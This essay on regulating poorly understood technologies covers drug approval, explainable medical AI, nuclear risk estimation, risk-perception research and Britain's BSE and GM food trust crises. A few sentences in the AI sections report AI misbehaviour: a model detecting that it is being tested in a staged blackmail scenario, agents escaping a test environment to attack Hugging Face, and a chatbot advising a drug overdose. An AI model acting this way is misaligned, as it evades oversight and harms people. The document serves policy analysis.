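US drug labels must state when nobody knows how the drug works. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) also requires a summary of what is known about the mechanism, from the cell up to the whole body, and says manufacturers should not fill the gap with speculation when the mechanism is unknown. The US label for injectable paracetamol, for example, states that its precise mechanism is not established. The man who took too many tablets on a chatbot's advice was therefore harmed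 by two products that their makers could not fully explain, although doctors had a well-tested safe dose for the drug.

The FDA still uses mechanistic explanations, and it relies on them more when trial evidence is thin. It traditionally preferred two successful trials. If a useless drug has a one in 40 chance of passing a trial by luck, it has only a one in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. In February 2026, senior FDA officials Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. That evidence can include the science of how the drug works, so an explanation may now replace a second trial. Al-Faruque reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced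 the policy.

Some genetic diseases are too rare for a normal trial. For treatments tailored to individual patients with these diseases, the FDA has proposed combining small trials with analysis of the mechanism and records of how the disease usually progresses, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*.

### Accuracy or explanation in medical AI

In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used the history of medicine to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the relevant causes. Doctors often lack comparable knowledge, so London thinks it is a mistake to hold them or their software to the same standard.

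London also points out that treatments based on plausible explanations have hurt patients. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but stopped a large trial early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, though someone presumably had a reason to think each would work.

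If a system that nobody can explain detects more disease than a simpler one, choosing the simpler one means missing some patients who could have been treated. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of benefits that make up for the missed cases. London still wants hospitals to use each opaque system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, test it against normal care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards.

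Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard replied in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023) that an accurate system does not help patients if doctors misuse or ignore it. People who have seen an algorithm make even a small mistake often reject its later advice, and this seems more common when they find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better treatment. The paper also cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can be as accurate as complex ones for many kinds of medical data.

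This is a good objection to judging a system by its accuracy alone, but a weaker one to London's position. Whether doctors with an opaque system treat patients better than doctors with an interpretable one is itself something a trial can measure, and London had already asked for trials of patients' health. The disagreement that remains is mainly about what hospitals should do before anyone has run those trials. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could bring large benefits and reject only a blanket preference for accuracy. (Citizens' juries in Britain also gave accuracy more weight in healthcare than elsewhere.)

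A case that both sides know well gives interpretability stronger support. Researchers led by Rich Caruana trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk. This was only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of them. London correctly replies that the prediction was accurate for patients who got the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. But checking the model's accuracy on past records would not have exposed the danger, because the pattern was real in those records. The researchers noticed it by reading the rules that a simpler model had learned. A trial might also have exposed the danger, but only after putting patients at risk.

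### How far an AI model resembles a drug

Some AI systems fit the drug model well. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It had one use, and the manufacturer did not let it keep learning afterwards. In a trial with about 800 patients, it detected 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. Device makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for updates in advance, so a product can still change after it is authorised.

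A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to test in this way. A drug trial supports a claim about one molecule, at stated doses, for a stated condition. The same chatbot may answer a question about paracetamol, draft a will and write software within an hour, and good results on one task are weak evidence of how it will do on the others. A drug's use is not completely fixed either, because doctors can prescribe it for uses that the FDA has not approved. But a doctor normally makes that decision for a particular patient, while chatbot users mostly decide for themselves what to use the chatbot for.

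Relying on a drug trial also means assuming that next year's pill will be the same as this year's. A developer may change a chatbot every few weeks, and Bengio and colleagues found that test scores can be a poor guide to behaviour even when the model stays the same. Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, as in the staged blackmail test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This undermines the main reason for trusting a trial without an explanation, which is that the product should act the same way afterwards.

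An AI model would also be harder to recall than a medicine. Inspectors recovered more than 97% of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, but if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the network), anyone can copy them and nobody can collect all the copies.

### The case for and against approval before release

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a new federal agency whose approval would be required before anyone could sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms. Developers would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken adequate steps against misuse. Tutt thought lawsuits and criminal penalties would not be enough, partly because it is hard to establish who is to blame when an algorithm causes harm. Some recent US bills would require approval for advanced AI models.

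The best argument for this is that companies produce good evidence when they cannot sell without it. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, made a similar case in its 2024 report *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The history supports it. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group, and the FDA was still receiving terrible studies in the 1960s. After it began rejecting them, companies learned to define in advance what a trial would measure and how they would analyse the results. Congress made approval depend on drug tests when those tests were still unreliable, as tests of AI models are today.

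Requiring approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Later comparisons with Britain, where the number also fell, suggest that the law caused only part of the decline. Delaying a useful AI model could likewise harm people who would have benefited from it, and these people are harder to identify than the victims of a bad product.

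Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell argued in 2024 that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, because regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody knows the full range of possible harms, and many different companies may build on one model. They thought better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make approval more workable. For now, their position seems the stronger one on general-purpose models, but approval for a stated use already works for narrow systems such as IDx-DR.

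Approval before release could also come too late. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of an internal test environment, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them. Drug law also covers testing. Since 1963, companies have had to give the FDA safety data, including results from animals, before they test an experimental drug on people. An AI regulator that did the same would have to examine some models before their developers had finished testing them.

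## Nuclear power and the measurement of perceived risk, 1957 to 1988

When the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, physicists understood the chain reaction in a reactor and could explain how a meltdown would start. Aspirin, by contrast, was used for seventy years without an explanation of how it worked. But no commercial reactor had ever had a severe accident, so engineers could not test the safety of nuclear power by counting outcomes, as a drug trial does with hundreds of patients.

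In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published its first estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be. It put the toll at about 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Its experts' estimates of the likelihood ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. The argument over how likely such an accident was went on for decades and led psychologists to measure what people mean when they call a technology risky.

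### Estimating accidents nobody had seen

The most ambitious attempt to estimate the likelihood of a serious reactor accident was the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led it. Because his team could not observe meltdowns, it collected records of how often ordinary pumps, valves and switches fail and combined them using two kinds of diagram. A *fault tree* starts from the failure of a safety system and works backwards to the part failures that could produce it. An *event tree* starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and works forwards through each safety system that should respond.

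In an invented example, a reactor's emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough alone, and each fails to start one time in 100. The fault tree shows that the cooling fails only if both pumps fail, which happens 1/100 × 1/100, or one time in 10,000. A main cooling pipe breaks once in every 1,000 years of a reactor's operation. Multiplying the two figures in the event tree gives 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one accident in 10 million reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors would expect one accident every 100,000 years.

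The first multiplication is right only if the pumps fail independently. If a technician leaves the valves of both pumps shut one time in 1,000, the cooling fails about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and the accident becomes about 11 times as likely. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks it will underestimate the risk, and nothing in the calculation will show the error.

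WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It estimated that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near the most people, would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. *Rating the Risks*, by the Oregon psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), put the odds against such an accident in any one year at about two million to one with 100 reactors running. According to the summary of WASH-1400, 100 reactors were about as likely to kill a person as falling meteorites.

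The physicist John Holdren objected in 1976 that reactors are too complicated for anyone to justify such small accident probabilities. The chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is far larger than the calculated chance of an accident. This is a good reason not to take the figure literally, though it does not show whether the figure is too high or too low.

A review group under another physicist, Harold Lewis, reached a similar conclusion for the NRC in 1978. It approved of fault trees and event trees and wanted regulators to use them more, but it could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. It was confident that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, partly because the data were thin and partly because of how the study handled common causes. Errors also compound, so if the failure rates of the pipe and each pump in the example above were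 all three times too low, the answer would be 27 times too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary.

### Three Mile Island

About ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The back-up pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on both their lines closed. Operators discovered this after eight minutes, and the delay probably did not change the outcome.

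A different valve opened to relieve the pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They concluded from other readings that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

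President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. Its report in October, seven months after the accident, explained in detail what had happened. The operators had made serious mistakes, but their training was poor and the control room was confusing. A valve had stuck open in the same way at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer had pressed for a warning to other plants, but none reached Three Mile Island in time. Much of the explanation was that the NRC and the industry had not acted on what they knew.

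One accident is weak evidence about a rate. American reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years by then, and on WASH-1400's figure the chance of a core melt in that time was about one in 40. The accident therefore suggests that the figure was too low but doesn't prove it. WASH-1400 had made a more useful finding, also correct, that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the danger than the giant pipe breaks that regulators concentrated on. The Lewis group had complained that regulators were neglecting this finding.

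### From accident statistics to questionnaires

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had run a nuclear company, tried to estimate how much risk the public would accept by using accident statistics rather than asking people. He assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, and that the statistics would reflect it. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, a chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein from the early 1980s, he concluded that acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He also concluded that they would accept about 1,000 times as much risk from something they choose, such as skiing, as from something they do not, such as food preservatives.

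But people may put up with a risk because they have never heard of it, or because nobody gave them a say. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) therefore asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, whether 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, were safe enough. Half of their judgements were that the activity or technology should be safer, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already struck the right balance. They did accept somewhat more risk from things they thought beneficial, as Starr had claimed.

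Participants also rated each of the 30 on nine seven-point scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death or injury comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows the risk
- how far skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
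- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The question about science is only loosely related to opacity, though no other question in this research comes closer. It concerns whether scientists know the *risk* of a technology, which they can know without understanding how the technology works. An anaesthetic with well-measured side effects would count as well known to science even if its mechanism were unknown.

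The researchers later gave the same list to other groups. League members and college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth, and experts ranked it 20th. Experts' ratings closely followed estimated annual deaths, while lay people's ratings followed them only moderately.

One reason is that lay people were thinking about catastrophe. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The paper contrasted these answers with WASH-1400's figure of 3,300 deaths. This comparison makes the public look more extreme than it was, because the 3,300 left out later cancers. WASH-1400 expected about 1,500 fatal cancers a year for some decades after the worst accident it considered, so someone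 who guessed 40,000 deaths in all would have been close to the official estimate.

### The dread and unknown factors

The nine scales overlap. For example, people who think a hazard is new usually also think that those exposed to it know little about the risk. *Factor analysis* finds how many separate things a set of overlapping scales measures. It might show, for instance, that two numbers per pupil, one for mathematics and one for languages, capture most of the differences between pupils' marks in algebra, geometry, French and Spanish.

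Researchers first average everyone's answers to give each hazard one score on each scale. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of scales (a correlation of 1 means that two things rise exactly in step, and 0 means that there is no such relationship). A computer finds the first factor, which is the weighted mix of the nine scales that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between hazards. The second factor is the mix that accounts for as much as possible of what remains, on condition that it has no correlation with the first. Researchers name the factors after looking at each scale's *loading*, which is its correlation with the factor.

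The two factors are usually called the *unknown factor* and the *dread factor*. The table gives their loadings from the 1978 study and from a 2013 repeat with 75 Americans, reported in *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016). The signs for control and newness have been reversed so that positive numbers always point towards the more alarming answer.

| The risk seems | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
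|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

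The 2013 results fit the pattern that textbooks describe, in which delay, newness and ignorance group under the unknown factor, and catastrophe, dread and lack of control group under the dread factor. The 1978 pattern was messier, and lack of control belonged mainly to the unknown factor. In both years, the two factors together accounted for at least 80% of the differences between hazards.

Slovic's group later studied 90 hazards and 18 characteristics and got a tidier result, which became famous through Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, *Perception of Risk*. The article mapped hazards on two factors, how much people dreaded them and how unknown their risks seemed. Nuclear reactors and radioactive waste were high on both, and bicycles were low on both. People dreaded dams and commercial aviation but considered their risks well known, whereas microwave ovens caused little dread but their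 risks seemed unknown.

### Regulation before an accident, investigation after it

Dread predicted what people wanted governments to control much better than scientific ignorance did. Slovic and colleagues averaged 95 lay people's ratings of 30 hazards. Perceived risk correlated 0.68 with dread and 0.71 with how likely a mishap was to be fatal. It correlated only 0.24 with "unknown to science", which could easily be due to chance with so few hazards. The higher the perceived risk, the more people wanted it reduced, with a correlation of 0.81. The results for strict regulation appear only in a chart, from which the researchers conclude that people wanted stricter regulation of hazards that scored higher on the dread factor.

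By 2013 nuclear power had dropped from an extreme position on the unknown factor to tenth of the 30 hazards, yet it still had the second-highest perceived risk, behind handguns. Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that "unknown to science" did not help predict perceived risk once they accounted for the other eight scales. Hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed slightly less risky.

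This is weaker evidence about poorly understood technologies than it seems. Participants thought nearly all of the 30 risks were well known to science. On a scale where 1 meant "known precisely" and 7 "not known", the average was 2.4, and even food colouring, rated the least known, scored only 3.2. The study included no hazard that participants thought science understood poorly, so it can't show how people would react to one. The 2013 study also did not find the earlier link between how risky people think something is and how much they want that risk reduced. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list and, on average, considered that level of risk about acceptable.

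Scientific ignorance seems to matter more after an accident. Slovic's group asked 21 women to judge ten imaginary accidents. Some killed many people but revealed nothing new, such as two jumbo jets colliding on a runway (600 dead). Others killed few but suggested a hidden fault, such as a partial reactor meltdown that released no radiation outside the plant (one dead). The number of deaths predicted how much suffering the women thought an accident would cause, but not how much effort and money they wanted to spend on finding the cause and preventing a repeat. That depended more on how much the accident revealed about the hazard.

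The sample was tiny, and the accidents that revealed little included a meteorite strike and a hundred-year flood. The women may have thought an inquiry into those pointless. But a second study, in which 78 students rated 30 real hazards, supports the same conclusion. The students judged how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. Their answers correlated 0.71 with the unknown factor, 0.58 with the dread factor, and 0.92 with the two combined.

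This suggests that people demand control and explanation for partly different reasons. They want strict control of what they dread, whether or not scientists understand it. They want an investigation when an accident makes them doubt that anyone understands the hazard, even if hardly anyone has died.

### How small accidents have large effects

The accident at Three Mile Island killed nobody at the time, and researchers expected few or no later cancers from it. It still ruined the finances of the company that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. No formula based on the number of deaths would have predicted this. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain such cases using an idea from communications engineering, that a signal grows stronger or weaker as it passes between transmitters.

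In their account, an accident sends out signals, and scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends each pass on some of them, drop others and add their own interpretation. Repetition or drama can strengthen the signal. So can an open dispute between experts, because it makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. People then interpret what they have heard, often by asking what the accident shows about the competence of those in charge. (Slovic later ran an experiment on how good and bad news affects trust in the managers of a nuclear plant.) The public's reactions affect sales, insurance costs or laws, and these effects spread to other companies and even other industries.

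At Three Mile Island, the most alarming warning came from the government. Two days after the accident began, officials began to worry that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and news reports said that it could blow the top off the reactor within days. The NRC's calculations were wrong. The hydrogen, like the gas that some people had blamed for steamboat explosions, lacked the oxygen it needed to burn. By the time officials corrected the mistake, tens of thousands of people had left the area.

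Some responses to the accident may have increased the danger. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, but Kasperson and colleagues say that shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

Risk signals can also weaken, as they did for indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which killed many people but attracted little public interest. Kasperson and colleagues call this attenuation. They also hold that a strong public reaction may correct a technical assessment that left out lost trust or unfairness, so they do not treat amplification as a public error.

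Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, but amplification implies a baseline, and in practice they use experts' estimates of death and damage. Their social amplification framework also fits any outcome, because a strong public reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation. It is a useful checklist for reconstructing what happened at Three Mile Island, but the NRC could not have used it to predict which accident would have such effects. Kasperson and colleagues write that they are not offering a fully developed theory.

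### Averages and worldviews

The strong correlations in this research compare hazards, using ratings averaged over everyone who took part. Averaging cancels out both careless answers and real disagreement. Slovic and colleagues tested how much this mattered by checking, for each hazard separately, whether those among the same 95 people who dreaded it more also thought it riskier. The average correlation fell from 0.68 across hazards to 0.19 across people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences it accounts for, so dread accounted for 46% of the differences between hazards but only about 4% of the differences between people. For "unknown to science", the correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.01.

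Some of that drop is an artefact, because one person's answer on a seven-point scale is a noisy measurement, and noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. A separate study of 367 people, chosen to include both Sierra Club members and nuclear engineers, found many of the same relationships when it compared individuals. The averages therefore explain fairly well why nuclear power alarms people more than X-rays do, but not why it alarms some people more than others.

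In *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) reanalysed the averages for 84 of the 90 hazards and found that dread and perceived risk differ. Hazards that people expected to kill more of the population seemed riskier, but people did not dread them more. A regulator could therefore save many lives without making people dread a technology any less. Whether people took the risk voluntarily made no difference once the analysis included other characteristics, such as the threat to future generations, which counts against Starr's factor of 1,000. They left out "known to science" because they thought that most respondents could not judge how much scientists know.

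The researchers had also chosen the characteristics themselves. When other psychologists let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody mentioned future generations, although people treat the subject as important when asked about it in a questionnaire. People could likewise treat scientific ignorance as important when asked about it but not bring it up themselves.

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to the whole approach in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Their *cultural theory of risk* holds that people fear whatever threatens the way they think society should work. Egalitarians, who distrust hierarchy, fear nuclear power because large and distant organisations run it. Individualists suspect that such fears are an excuse for regulating business, and people who respect hierarchy accept what the proper experts have approved. On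 this view, dread of nuclear power and opposition to it both come from the same worldview, so a dread rating does not explain the opposition.

Cultural theory offers a reason why a business club was so much calmer about nuclear power than the League of Women Voters, while the map of hazards does not. But surveys have given the theory only modest support. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found in the 1990s that worldviews typically accounted for roughly 5 to 10% of the differences between people in perceived risk. A single rating such as dread accounted for about as much, and several ratings together accounted for more. The cultural theorists were right that averages hide political disagreement, but their claim that worldviews explain more than the ratings do has not held up well.

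### Ratings of diseases and of AI

The two-factor pattern also depends on the hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) used American surveys about COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. In all four cases, "unknown to scientists" stayed on the unknown factor, and catastrophe, dread and fatality stayed on the dread factor. But in two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Control had grouped with the unknown factor in 1978 and with the dread factor in 2013, so it does not seem firmly tied to either. This fits the idea that wanting something under control and wanting to understand it are separate concerns, although the surveys measured beliefs about diseases and vaccines, not demands on a government.

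The closest comparable study for AI, *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts on how likely, risky, useful and good they considered 71 things that AI might do within ten years. The survey did not cover dread or whether science understands the risk, so its results cannot be used to place AI on Slovic's map. It also did not cover what governments should do about AI, which pollsters have asked separately.

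On a scale from −100 to 100, the public gave the 71 scenarios an average risk of 35 and the experts gave them 19. The public also saw less benefit (−5, against 15 for the experts). In their overall opinions, the public gave risk about half the weight of benefit, and the experts gave it a third. This resembles the old disagreement over nuclear power, except that here the researchers had no death statistics to show which group was closer to the truth.

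The public gave its highest risk ratings mostly to familiar abuses of power. Misuse by criminals came first with 68, followed by AI that supervises people's private lives and AI that determines warfare. AI that destroys humanity scored only 42, perhaps because people thought it unlikely. AI that humans can no longer control scored 57, eighth of the 71. The public thought this loss of control was more likely than not, and the experts thought the opposite.

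One scenario was an AI that "explains its decisions". Experts gave it 52 for how good it would be, while the public gave it 6. It was still the public's twelfth most welcome scenario, because most of the others got negative scores. Each person saw only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 230 members of the public and 25 experts rated each one. With so few experts, their scores for single scenarios are rough.

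## Failed official reassurance and research on trust, 1986 to 2005

Between 1986 and 2003, British officials repeatedly told people that food was safe before scientists knew enough to be sure. They expected radioactive caesium from Chernobyl to clear from sheep within weeks, but it persisted for decades. They described the danger to people from BSE, a cattle disease, as remote, but it later killed 178 people. Nobody has shown that the genetically modified (GM) food then on sale did comparable harm, yet much of the public rejected it. In the same years, psychologists who had studied dread of nuclear power began to study how people decide whether to trust those who manage a hazard.

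### Sheep after Chernobyl

Thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed caesium from the Chernobyl reactor onto the British uplands. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food found lamb from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, with 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, above the official limit of 1,000. On 20 June it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks (Nisbet, 2026, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*).

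The ministry chose three weeks because lambs excrete caesium quickly, so the concentration in their meat halves about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels would fall to about 450 in three weeks, as long as it ate clean grass. Government scientists expected the grass to be clean because caesium sticks to clay, which keeps it out of plants. But according to *Ecological lessons from the Chernobyl accident*, their advice came from studies of lowland farms, where the soil has a lot of clay and little organic matter. Upland soil is acidic and full of organic matter, so the caesium stayed mobile and kept getting into new grass and then into the sheep.

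On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite. The restrictions had initially covered more than 9,000 farms and 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock, and the last of them ended only in June 2012.

In the late 1980s, the sociologist Brian Wynne and his colleagues interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers, who earned most of their yearly income from selling lambs and did not have enough pasture to keep them for longer. The farmers found that government scientists spoke with too much certainty, rarely admitted mistakes and did not ask what farmers knew about sheep. In one experiment, scientists spread a clay mineral on fenced plots to see whether it would trap the caesium. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would do badly in pens. Wynne says the scientists later abandoned the experiment for that reason but never acknowledged the farmers' advice.

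Some farmers also suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists had measured radioactivity along the coast but not in the hills, so they had no earlier figures to compare with those from 1986. According to Wynne, the scientists first attributed the contamination to Chernobyl and later conceded that about half of the caesium had come from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

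The farmers did think well of scientists from a local research institute who stayed on their farms and admitted what they did not know. *The science of the lambs*, a chapter by the sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch, quotes a farmers' union representative: "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" Interviews with people who were losing money cannot show how common these views were, and Nisbet found that some younger farmers saw the testing as necessary to keep customers' confidence. The farmers were still right that the ministry was overconfident.

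The ministry controlled the hazard much better than it explained it. From August 1986, inspectors measured caesium in live sheep, which they could do without understanding how it behaved in the soil. They marked any animal above the limit with paint, and nobody could slaughter it until it passed a later test. In 1989 inspectors also checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none above the limit.

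### BSE and the announcement of March 1996

Government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. They came to suspect cattle feed that contained the remains of sheep and other cattle. In Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, the minister says he banned such feed from 18 July 1988, as soon as it emerged as the probable source. He made this good decision while scientists still disagreed about what kind of agent caused the disease.

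They knew much less about whether people could catch BSE. A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that the risk "appears remote". It reasoned partly from scrapie, a similar disease that had been present in British sheep for more than 200 years with no evidence that it infected people. The working party also warned that the implications would be serious if it was wrong, and the minister repeated that warning to Parliament.

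Southwood was less calm in private. In July 1989 he wrote to another expert about a "moderately high" risk that injections made with British cattle serum could transmit BSE to people (Farmers Weekly, *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989*, 1998). He later told the public inquiry that his working party had played down this danger because a stronger warning might have made people refuse vaccines, which could have led to deaths (Farmers Weekly, *Health Dept played down BSE threat*, 1999). This was a serious reason, but the public got a milder assessment than the experts' own.

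In November 1989 the government banned brain, spinal cord and some other cattle organs from human food. Six months later vets diagnosed a similar disease in a domestic cat, although scrapie was not known to infect cats. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

When officials said beef was safe, they often meant it was safe if slaughterhouses removed the banned organs. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) found that some of their statements omitted this condition, giving the impression that people could not catch BSE at all. The government never told the public that new scientific findings had made infection seem more likely, although it had not hidden the findings themselves.

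The reassurance also weakened the precautions, because the people who had to carry out and enforce them heard it too. Nobody had told these people that human lives might depend on the precautions. In 1995 inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that slaughterhouses had passed for human food.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. By October 2000, when an inquiry led by the judge Nicholas Phillips published its findings, more than 80 people had died or were dying of the human form, most of them young. The inquiry concluded that ministers and officials had not lied, but had believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. One witness called this "leaning into the wind", according to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*. The inquiry judged that their "campaign of reassurance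 was a mistake" and that the public felt betrayed.

The government had taken sensible precautions against a danger from BSE that it did not expect to materialise, so calling the episode a cover-up is too simple. In 1990 it could have told people that the risk to them was probably small, that nobody could be sure, and that it had banned certain organs in case the experts were wrong. That statement would have reduced beef sales somewhat, but it would still have been true after March 1996.

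The inquiry recommended that advisory committees stop softening their assessments to avoid alarm, and The Independent quoted its statement that "uncertainty can justify action". Just Food reported that the new Food Standards Agency had promised to tell people when there was uncertainty and risk.

### The deficit model

The *deficit model* is critics' name for the belief that people oppose a technology because they know too little science, and that they will accept it once they learn more. In a British survey from the late 1980s, over a third of people thought the Sun goes round the Earth, and 46% did not know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. Gregory, who describes these results, says they appeared to support the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, which had already recommended better communication of science to the public.

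The House of Lords science committee moved away from this approach in its report *Science and Society*, published in early 2000. Down To Earth's *Demystifying science* quotes the report's opening, which says that BSE had "rocked" public confidence in scientific advice to government. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003) says the committee wanted scientific institutions to be more open and to make dialogue with the public a normal part of their decisions. Later in 2000, the science minister and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, wrote in *Science and the Public*, published by the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust, that most people agreed the deficit model was "less relevant today".

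BSE supports the committee's view. A public education campaign in 1990 would probably have taught people that BSE was likely to behave like scrapie. In Cumbria, the ministry itself lacked knowledge about upland soil. More science lessons would not have helped in either case, because the official account was incomplete or wrong. People also had questions that science could not settle, such as who would profit from a new food and who would pay if it caused harm.

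Critics of the deficit model may have made it sound cruder than what most scientists believed. Nerlich (2017) looked for the model's origins and asked which early studies showed that anyone had held it. Some scientists seem to think this way, but the name and description came from the model's critics.

Later research suggests that knowledge makes some difference. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes to it. In 2019 Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues reported that students who spent five weeks learning the science behind GM food became more positive about it. That same year Philip Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of GM food tended to know the least about it while thinking they knew the most. Education can change some minds, but the link between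 knowledge and attitudes across whole populations is too weak to explain most opposition.

### GM food and the public debate of 2003

In February 1996, British supermarkets began selling a purée labelled as made from GM tomatoes. It cost less than ordinary purée and sold well for about two years. GM soya arrived from America later in 1996, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which products contained it.

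In August 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory. Newspapers campaigned against GM food the following winter, and supermarkets began to remove it. STEPS Centre's *Safety is just the start if we want good regulation* argues that earlier food scares had already destroyed public trust when his research, and studies of monarch butterflies and Mexican maize, cast doubt on official assurances.

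Some of that research was weak. The Royal Society judged Pusztai's experiments flawed, *Nature* said the maize paper it had published did not have enough evidence to justify publication, and field studies found that the crops posed little danger to butterfly populations. The officials' position that approved GM food is safe to eat has held up well. But they had also said beef was safe, and after that assurance failed, most shoppers could not judge for themselves whether to believe the one about GM food.

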